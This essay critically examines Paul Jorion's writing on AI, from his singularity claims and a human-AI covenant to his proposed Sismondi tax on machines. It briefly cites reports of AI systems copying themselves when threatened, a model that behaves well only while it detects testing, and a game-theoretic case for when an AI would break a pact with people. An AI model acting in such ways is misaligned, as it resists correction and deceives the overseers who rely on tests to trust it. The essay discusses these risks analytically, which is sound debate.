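After GPT-4 appeared, Jorion shifted from the idea that AI would replace humanity to the idea that it could rescue it. He said that "the cavalry has arrived", but told Ribot that people might still not solve everything, even though there was now "immense hope". He told L'Écho that warming and resource depletion called for major technical solutions, and that AI offered them. His best example was AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. The newspaper had asked him to weigh the dangers against the opportunities, but his printed answer mentions only opportunities.

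AlphaFold is a real achievement, but it does little to solve the problem that had made Jorion despair. In 2016 he said that governments sign climate agreements and then ignore them. A better solar panel helps only if it becomes so cheap that people use it even when governments ignore their agreements.

Jorion had little patience with people who feared AI. Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had left Google, and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had both said they were frightened or discouraged, and Jorion found their remarks "a little sad and desolate". He told Ribot that "if we want to create panic", we can say that AI would want to wipe out people as vermin.

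Jorion (2024) diagnoses this fear in *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity*, an essay of 5 March for the French online daily AOC. He writes that humanity has never recovered its spirits since learning that individuals die, and that it now has to accept that it is no longer the cleverest species. He may be right about the mood, but explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it's false, and "vermin" is a weak version of the belief.

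The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the stronger version in a story that Jorion calls utterly ridiculous. As Jorion tells it, a superintelligent AI convinces itself that paperclips are the solution to everything and starves humanity to make them. But in Bostrom's story, people give the AI that goal. It harms them without any hostility, because it is very good at pursuing the goal and they are using materials it could turn into paperclips. Jorion mocks the paperclips without explaining why a very intelligent machine couldn't have a stupid goal.

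### The Prince and the honest man

The rest of the AOC essay is about who should tell the public that the singularity has happened. Jorion had GPT-4 write two portraits. The Prince, modelled on Machiavelli's, asks whether disclosure would strengthen or weaken his position, and may keep the secret to prevent panic while he prepares. The "honest man", an old French ideal of the cultivated and moderate person, tells everybody and argues for public debate, audits and redress for people harmed by AI. Jorion concludes that the Prince's power comes from control and the honest man's from transparency. This contrast is too simple, because GPT-4's honest man also wants control, provided it is democratic.

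Jorion then applies the pair to OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after 745 of the firm's 770 employees demanded his return and threatened to resign. Jorion supposes that the leadership knew the singularity had arrived but was split over whether to say so, and that the board removed Altman because it feared he was about to blurt it out. He reasons that if this supposition makes sense of an obscure affair, it becomes more likely to be true.

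He has four pieces of evidence:

- At a summit in San Francisco, before his dismissal, Altman said that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance".
- A day earlier, at an event about art, Altman had described a moment of fear over whether the new systems were a tool or a creature.
- In October Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had hinted that the existing model might already be able to state a new mathematical conjecture.
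- Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a major discovery.

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it would be surprising were the hypothesis false. Chief executives often talk about the frontier of discovery, and the remark about a creature, as Jorion quotes it, describes how other people had reacted. The Reuters report is stronger evidence, but a major discovery need not be a singularity.

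Later accounts give a different reason for Altman's dismissal. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI summarised the findings of an outside law firm. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and ruled out concern over safety or the pace of development. Altman was running the company again by then, so its summary deserves some caution. But on a podcast that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted him out, also described a loss of trust. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

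Jorion casts Altman as the honest man who demands transparency and the board as the Prince who keeps secrets. But the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it, and Jorion himself quotes a newspaper report of this complaint. Jorion also dates the singularity to GPT-4, which OpenAI had by then been selling to the public for eight months, so it is hard to see what was left to hide.

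In discussing the board members' motives, Jorion turns to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. He describes it as utilitarianism and libertarianism with some of the Gospels mixed in, and compares it to the Calvinist idea that wealth is a mark of salvation. He recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, was one of its apostles, and he thinks its leaders had decided that the end justifies the means. He says the movement has spent heavily to spread distrust of AI, and he suspects that its rich backers, whom he calls "narcissistic megalomaniacs", fear losing their power to something cleverer.

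Jorion had reason to criticize FTX, and two of the directors who voted against Altman did have ties to the movement. His charge about motives is weaker, because Hinton has much the same fear and has no large philanthropy to protect. The donors' warnings about AI could still be correct even if every donor were as vain as Jorion thinks.

Jorion's complaint about the law is easier to accept. He writes that nobody should leave the safety of AI to palace revolutions, and that regulation has become a "pathetic" contest between slow legislatures and explosive change, but he doesn't suggest how to make legislatures faster. He presents his own programme by printing GPT-4's guess at what he would say, which includes democratic oversight and sharing the benefits, and adding his proposed tax on machines that replace workers.

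### Taking control, and the armies

As late as February 2025, Jorion still wanted people to control AI. In their weekly newsletter, *Intelligence & Société*, Jorion and Jueun Ahn (2025) headed their conclusion with "Master AI rather than submit to it" and urged readers to "take control of it with determination". They wrote that regulation should anticipate risks without blindly slowing innovation. They also cited research reporting that some AI systems can copy themselves when they seem to be under threat, and asked at what point people should prevent this, but did not answer the question.

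According to the same issue, the singularity "took flight" in 2023. By Jorion's definition, people would already have lost control of technology then, so his call for them to take control makes sense only if he meant control over what governments and companies do with AI. Much of the newsletter is about that, but the question about copying concerns the machines themselves.

Military AI worried him more than rebellious AI. He told Ribot that AI needs a strict ethical framework and that the armed forces are ahead of everyone else on these issues. He called their ethics "particular", because they know that some other countries won't bother with ethics. When Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, he and Ahn took it as proof that such promises are a façade. They concluded that Europe must build its own AI if it wants a say in the rules. This is the reasoning behind most arms races,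 and it is in tension with his call for a strict framework.

In December 2024 Jorion asked on his blog whether AI might lead to wars without deaths. By late 2025 his tone was darker, and he predicted in a reply to a reader that the war in Ukraine would become less a ground war and more a war between two AIs, with a logic that people would struggle to follow. He thought AI would take power through its greater efficiency, without scheming. Another reader suggested how this could happen. If an officer's job shrinks to approving whatever the AI proposes, the human part of the decision could become negligible and disappear. This is a more believable route to losing control than anything in the Q* story, because it requires only a tired officer and a system that is usually right.

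### The covenant

In a May 2024 video, Jorion said that AIs talking to each other would drive progress, with less and less need for the human point of view, and offered this as a sign of the singularity. In 2026 Jorion presented it as the main danger. "Artificial intelligence may not destroy humanity," Jorion writes in *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, a post online by mid-March. "It may simply decide that humanity is no longer worth talking to."

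*Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* (Jorion, 2026) is a Palgrave Macmillan book subtitled "A Plea for a Human-AI Covenant". One bookseller's advance listing gives its publication date as 9 July 2026, and another's gives 3 August. Both booksellers list it at 232 pages. In August the title was at the top of Jorion's English blog, but with no announcement that the book was out, and no confirmation of its publication has turned up.

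Jorion argues that plans to control AI wrongly assume people can supervise something more intelligent than themselves. He concludes that human survival will depend on whether AIs have reasons to stay benevolent. He expects AIs to find it more efficient to talk among themselves, and thinks people may come to seem negligible to them. He therefore argues that people should seek a covenant, which he defines as a relationship "grounded in reciprocal expectations and stabilised trust", and should design AIs that remain understandable to people, as he says he did with ANELLA.

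Jorion reports that AIs "readily acknowledged" they might prefer each other's company, but this is weak evidence because chatbots readily agree with most suggestions. A larger problem is that he treats being ignored by AI as a mild alternative to extermination. People mostly ignore ants, yet kill them when building a house. A powerful AI that considered people negligible and had other uses for land and electricity could kill them in the same way, as in Bostrom's paperclip story.

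To explain what would hold such an AI to its side of the covenant, Jorion appeals to history, in which lasting settlements between unequal powers made coexistence preferable to conflict. But in those settlements the weaker side usually had something to withhold, such as labour, taxes or an alliance. Agreements have a poor record where the weaker side had little to withhold. The United States, for example, signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land.

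Game theory has a simple test for a pact that no court enforces. Suppose that each year of good relations with people is worth *b* to the AI. Breaking the pact would bring a single gain *g* and end those relations for good. The AI values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. Keeping the pact then pays only if

*δb* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*

With *δ* at 0.9, an AI that gets 1 unit a year from people (*b* = 1) will resist any temptation worth up to 9. If *b* is only 0.01, a temptation of 0.1 is enough to make it break the covenant. An AI that no longer finds people worth talking to has a *b* close to zero, so the covenant is weakest in the case Jorion wrote it for.

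Other parties could supply the missing reason. *Epistle to the Successor*, a text from the Effective Altruism Forum addressed to a future AI, points out that unless the AI is certain it will always dominate, it has an interest in a world where the strong respect property. By leaving people the conditions they need to live, it would show future partners that it can be trusted. This is the best answer available to Jorion, but it works only while the AI has doubts about its future, and only if those partners care how it treats people. They may not, since humans don't usually judge business partners by how they treat insects.

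Jorion's own answer is benevolence. In a short post, *AIs and humans*, he hopes that AIs will feel a kind of *philia*, the Greek word for friendship, towards people: "An unbalanced friendship, yet genuine." Such an AI would pass the test, since it would value people's welfare whatever they had to offer. It would also treat them well without a covenant, so the main task is to make AIs benevolent.

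Jorion offers little argument on this point. According to the publisher's description, intelligence arises from the coupling of entities and is inherently collaborative, which makes care a "structural necessity". But coupling can also be hostile. *Are Hinton's and Jorion's Views on Co-Evolution Compatible?*, a post on his own blog, describes a pair of neural networks in which one forges images and the other tries to catch the forgeries. Each improves only because the other does, but their coupling involves no care. Jorion also suggests AIs that people can understand, which would help people see that an AI had stopped caring but wouldn't make it care.

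The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel addresses the threat more directly in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He accepts a significant chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, but thinks people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Developers can influence an LLM's dispositions because they choose the training that produces them. Researchers call getting those dispositions right "alignment", and much of this work already aims at an AI that wants good things for people and doesn't merely obey. Jorion says that alignment is no longer merely a technical or political problem but an ethical one, "perhaps even a spiritual one". But it was always partly ethical, because someone has to decide what counts as good, and developers still face the technical problem of training a model to have the dispositions they choose.

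Unlike alignment, the covenant would require something of people in return, but Jorion's posts about the book don't say what. A sensible first clause would address a question he and Ahn had raised in the newsletter, which was what the law should do if an AI can suffer. He would also need to say who signs, because developers replace their models every few months and an agreement with one model doesn't bind the next.

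### The case for control

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, makes a strong and simple case for caution. He told Fortune (2025) that some outcomes are so bad that even a 1% chance of them is unacceptable. On that view, people can act without first settling whether a superior AI would be friendly. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI with no goals of its own to help keep other AIs safe. If it worked, people would have a capable assistant to help them supervise AI, which Jorion thinks they cannot do.

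Bengio also supported slowing down. He signed the open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explains that he signed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly and governments needed time to build protections. In October 2025 a further statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Hinton signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

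On 1 April 2023 Jorion reposted a Guardian article about the controversy over the first letter. The repost doesn't show what he thought, and no comment by him on either appeal has turned up.

Jorion borrows his general answer to the case for control from Hinton. He writes that the only clear precedent for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is an infant's power over its mother. It is a good image, but it doesn't support a covenant, because the infant has agreed to nothing and has nothing to trade. Its cries work because evolution had already made mothers care. Hinton himself has concluded that developers should build something like a maternal instinct into AI, which is a form of alignment, and he still signed the call for a ban.

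The comparison also assumes that the mother already exists. Jorion wavers on this, writing that human intelligence "may already have ceased" to be the most capable, but then arguing from what follows "if" AIs become more intelligent. If they aren't yet more intelligent in all areas, people can still decide what to build, test it and refuse to release it. These forms of control are also the only means by which anyone could make an AI benevolent, and people would still need some of them afterwards. A model that can tell when it is being tested can act like a friend just for the length of the test, so anyone who wanted to rely on its friendship would first need a way to examine its internal workings.

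## How would the Sismondi tax work?

Jorion's most concrete policy is a tax on the wealth that machines create when they replace workers. He named it after Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi (1773–1842), a Genevan economist and historian who saw the first factories spread across Europe. According to Jorion, Sismondi thought that a worker who loses a job to a machine should receive an income for life from the wealth the machine produces.

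### What Sismondi proposed

Sismondi worried about who gains from machines. He wanted economists to work out how the costs and benefits of new machines are divided among the social classes, as Gillard explains in *Sismondi et la question du progrès* (2011). In his main work, *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819), Sismondi mocked economists who cared only about output. He wrote that their ideal would be a king alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all the work of England.

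Sismondi's remedy, which Hérisson (1935) calls the "professional guarantee" in *Sismondi, réformateur social*, differed from the one Jorion describes. Sismondi reasoned that a wage should cover childhood, illness and old age as well as working days, but that competition pushed wages down to bare subsistence and employers kept the difference. He concluded that employers should support their workers when they became sick, old or unemployed, including when machines replaced them. Hérisson mentions neither a tax on machines nor a lifelong share of what a machine earns, and he notes that Sismondi never set out detailed rules.

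Jorion keeps Sismondi's principle that whoever profits should pay. Sismondi opposed England's poor tax because it made all of society pay for misfortunes from which only employers had profited. But Jorion wants machines to take over the work, while Sismondi expected his guarantee to hold some of them back. An employer who had to support dismissed workers, he reasoned, would install only machines that made the workers' jobs easier.

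### Jorion's version

Jorion describes the tax most fully in a chapter of *Vers un nouveau monde* ("Toward a New World") (Jorion, 2017), a short book with a preface by the heads of Solidaris, a Belgian socialist health insurer. Robot taxes were in the news that year because Bill Gates had backed the idea (Bruegel, 2021).

In the chapter, Jorion expects robots and software to replace people before long. He considers it a blessing that automata have taken over assembly-line work, but objects that investors and managers keep the proceeds. He also argues that when a machine works beside a person, the extra output appears in statistics as higher productivity. Once the machine replaces that person, there is no worker to compare it with, and the gain disappears into national totals.

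The tax would fall on the value added by the work of machines, robots and software. (Value added is what a business's output is worth, minus what it paid other businesses for supplies.) The machine's owner would presumably pay. Jorion proposes setting the rate on "the same scale" that applies to the people the machines replace, but he gives no percentage in the chapter or in his 2024 interview with L'Écho.

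That isn't enough to calculate the tax. Income tax rates usually rise with income, so the amount owed depends on whether a program that does the work of ten clerks is taxed as ten modest earners or as one high earner.

Jorion suggests paying the money either to the particular worker each machine replaced or into a common fund for all workers who have lost out to technology. In the same chapter, he also proposes spending it on free essentials for everybody. By 2024, this was the only use he mentioned to L'Écho, with housing, food and local transport as examples, so the main beneficiary had changed from the replaced worker to the whole population.

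### An example

The figures are invented. A firm replaces ten employees, who each cost it €50,000 a year, with software that costs €150,000 a year. For simplicity, the state taxes the firm's saving at 40%. Each of the ten is to receive €25,000 a year for life.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of ten workers | €500,000 |
| Cost of the software | €150,000 |
| The firm's saving | €350,000 |
| Tax at 40% of the saving | €140,000 |
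| Ten incomes of €25,000 | €250,000 |
| Shortfall | €110,000 |

The tax yields €14,000 for each worker, a little over half of what they need. Covering the full need would take a tax rate of 71%.

This gets worse over time, because someone who loses a job at 45 may live another forty years, but the saving is unlikely to last that long. Once rival firms buy similar software, they will cut their prices and the saving will pass to customers, while the ten people will still need their money. Under Sismondi's guarantee, the employer owes the person support whatever the machine earns, but the guarantee is worth nothing if the employer goes bankrupt. A common fund for replaced workers spreads these risks, since firms that are still profitable help to pay for workers whose old employers have gone out of business.

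Free essentials for everyone would cost much more. Suppose the firm is in a town of 1,000 people, where free essentials cost €3,500 per person a year, or €3.5 million in total. The firm's €140,000 would provide €140 per person. To cover the full cost, the town would need 25 such firms, which together had eliminated 250 jobs, or one for every four inhabitants, including children and pensioners. The fund would therefore have the least money in the early years, when the first workers lose their jobs and almost everyone else is still earning.

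To finance what he promises, Jorion probably needs to tax machines at a higher rate than people, rather than on the "same scale". Say the state used to collect €200,000 a year in income tax and social contributions on the ten workers. If it taxes the software exactly as it taxed them, it collects the same €200,000. That replaces the lost revenue but leaves little for new incomes or free housing, unless the software produces much more than the ten people did.

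### Free essentials or a universal income?

Jorion prefers free essentials to a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether rich or poor. In 2017 he listed the essentials as food, housing, clothing, health care, education, transport and an internet connection. He borrows the principle from Robespierre, who argued in 1792 that whatever people need to stay alive is common property and that only the surplus can be private.

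Jorion's main objection to a universal income is that others would take the money by raising prices. Landlords used to raise rents when wages went up. He writes that in 2009 the United States gave young households $4,000 towards buying a home, and that prices jumped by the same amount. This is a poor example, because the federal credit for first-time buyers was worth up to $8,000 that year and American house prices fell on average over the year. The reasoning is sounder where homes are scarce, because tenants with more money bid up rents. It applies less to food, because farmers and shops can supply more of it.

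His other example comes from fishing, a trade he knows from his early fieldwork in Brittany. French fishermen who sometimes found no buyer for their catch won a guaranteed minimum price. Buyers then offered that minimum and seldom more. Jorion fears that under a universal income, many employers would likewise pay only a symbolic euro. But a fisherman has to sell his catch before it goes bad, whereas a worker with a guaranteed income can turn down the euro and stay at home, which should push up wages for unpleasant jobs.

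He is more convincing when he warns that a hostile government could cut the payment. But such a government could also cut free services, and writing the welfare state into the constitution, as he proposes, could protect either.

In 2024 Jorion added an argument about cost, telling L'Écho that a British study, which he didn't name, had found free essentials to cost "three times less" than a universal income. The most likely candidate is *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017), a University College London report that proposed "universal basic services". According to The Independent, *Social prosperity for the future* estimated that paying all UK citizens £73.10 a week, the unemployment benefit at the time, would cost almost £250 billion a year, while wider services would cost about £42 billion. If this is the study Jorion meant, he understated the gap, because £42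 billion is about a sixth of £250 billion.

But the two sums pay for very different things. The £250 billion is roughly £3,800 a year for each of some 66 million people, before subtracting what the state would save on the benefits the payment would replace. The £42 billion pays for additions to what Britain already provides, and the most expensive kinds of help go only to people in need. The Week's *Could universal basic services stop ‘rise of robots’?* lists 1.5 million rent-free homes for those who need them most, a third of meals for 2.2 million poor households, and free travel and internet access. Jorion, however, told L'Écho that he wants essentials free for "the entire population". Britain has about 27 million households, so providing all their meals would take about 37 times as many meals as the plan covers.

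The British plan doesn't tax machines either. The Institute for Global Prosperity, which published the report, says changes to the personal allowance, the amount people can earn before paying income tax, could cover the whole cost. The Independent describes a cut from £11,800 to £4,300. At the basic rate of 20%, that would take £1,500 a year from an ordinary worker. The report makes a fair case that targeted services are cheaper than cash for everyone, but it offers little support for free housing and food for everyone, paid for by machine owners.

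### Objections to taxing robots

*Les enjeux d’une taxe sur les robots* (Conseil d’orientation des retraites, 2019), a working paper by the secretariat of France's pensions council, discusses the practical difficulties of taxing robots. The subject matters to the council because contributions levied on wages pay for most French pensions.

The law would first have to define a robot. The paper starts with a definition that the European Parliament proposed in 2017, which requires a physical body, however small. ChatGPT doesn't have one, and Jorion now expects software like it to threaten office workers and creators. He avoids this gap by taxing machines, robots and software alike, but that makes it hard to limit what the tax covers. According to the paper, water pipes put 20,000 Parisian water carriers out of work in the nineteenth century. A tax on everything that replaces labour would have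 to include the pipes, along with spreadsheets and washing machines.

Then someone has to measure what the machine contributes. One method is to tax a notional wage, meaning what a person would have earned for the same task. Oberson (2020), in a book on taxing robots, also examines taxing their use. Taxing a notional wage has a precedent in France, which until 1965 taxed homeowners on the rent they would otherwise have paid. To avoid taxing the firm twice, the Conseil d’orientation des retraites suggests letting it deduct the notional wage from its profits if it doesn't also deduct the machine's depreciation.

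A notional wage is easy enough to set in the year when ten clerks leave, but much harder to set twenty years later, when nobody does that job by hand any more. A new company that never employed clerks has replaced no one, so it might pay nothing while its older competitor pays the full tax. Jorion partly recognizes the problem when he writes that the machine's contribution becomes invisible once the worker has gone, but he offers no way to measure that contribution.

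Economists also worry that the tax would discourage useful investment. Firms that automate may sell more and earn larger taxable profits, and some of the gain may reach workers as higher pay or customers as lower prices. Supporters can reasonably reply that a moderate, perhaps temporary, tax is worthwhile even if it slows the adoption of disruptive technology, as an article published by the World Economic Forum (2017) argues. The revenue could pay for wage insurance for people who have to change careers. Jorion could accept a slower transition if it were fairer, but he can't let the tax stop automation, because his proposal for free essentials depends on machines replacing people.

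Firms might also leave. The council warns that if owners can move their capital abroad, the burden of the tax falls on those who stay behind, including the workers it was supposed to protect. Software is easier to move than a factory. Taxing its use would help, because a firm in Lyon would then pay in France even if the program ran on a computer in Virginia, but the firm could still move the whole department there. Jorion proposes that European countries agree on a common approach before any acts alone, which would reduce the problem within Europe but not beyond it. Sismondi faced the same objection. Hérisson writes that Sismondi wanted international labour rules, and even thought that the community of nations should be able to impose them on a country that refused.

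In *A Tax on Robots*, Varoufakis (2024), the former Greek finance minister, prefers to avoid most of these measurements. He would make the big technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay every citizen an equal dividend. Nobody would need to define a robot or estimate what a replaced clerk would have earned. But the trust would receive nothing from a company that paid no dividends, and a European government would struggle to make an American company issue shares. Jorion would presumably also object that the dividend is a small universal income, which landlords could capture.

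### Is AI taking the jobs?

The council itself concluded that the case for a robot tax rests on the fragile assumption that machines can substitute perfectly for people. It cited an American estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. But it also noted that countries with many industrial robots don't necessarily have the lowest employment. This was three years before ChatGPT, and evidence about industrial robots is of little use for predicting what LLMs will do to office work.

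The newer evidence on young workers is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

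None of this amounts to the rapid disappearance of work that Jorion predicted in 2017. The French figures also suggest a flaw in the individual version of his tax. If firms use AI mainly to avoid hiring, they may dismiss nobody, and a graduate who never got the job can't show which machine took it. A common fund could still help her, but only if it dropped the requirement that a machine had replaced her.
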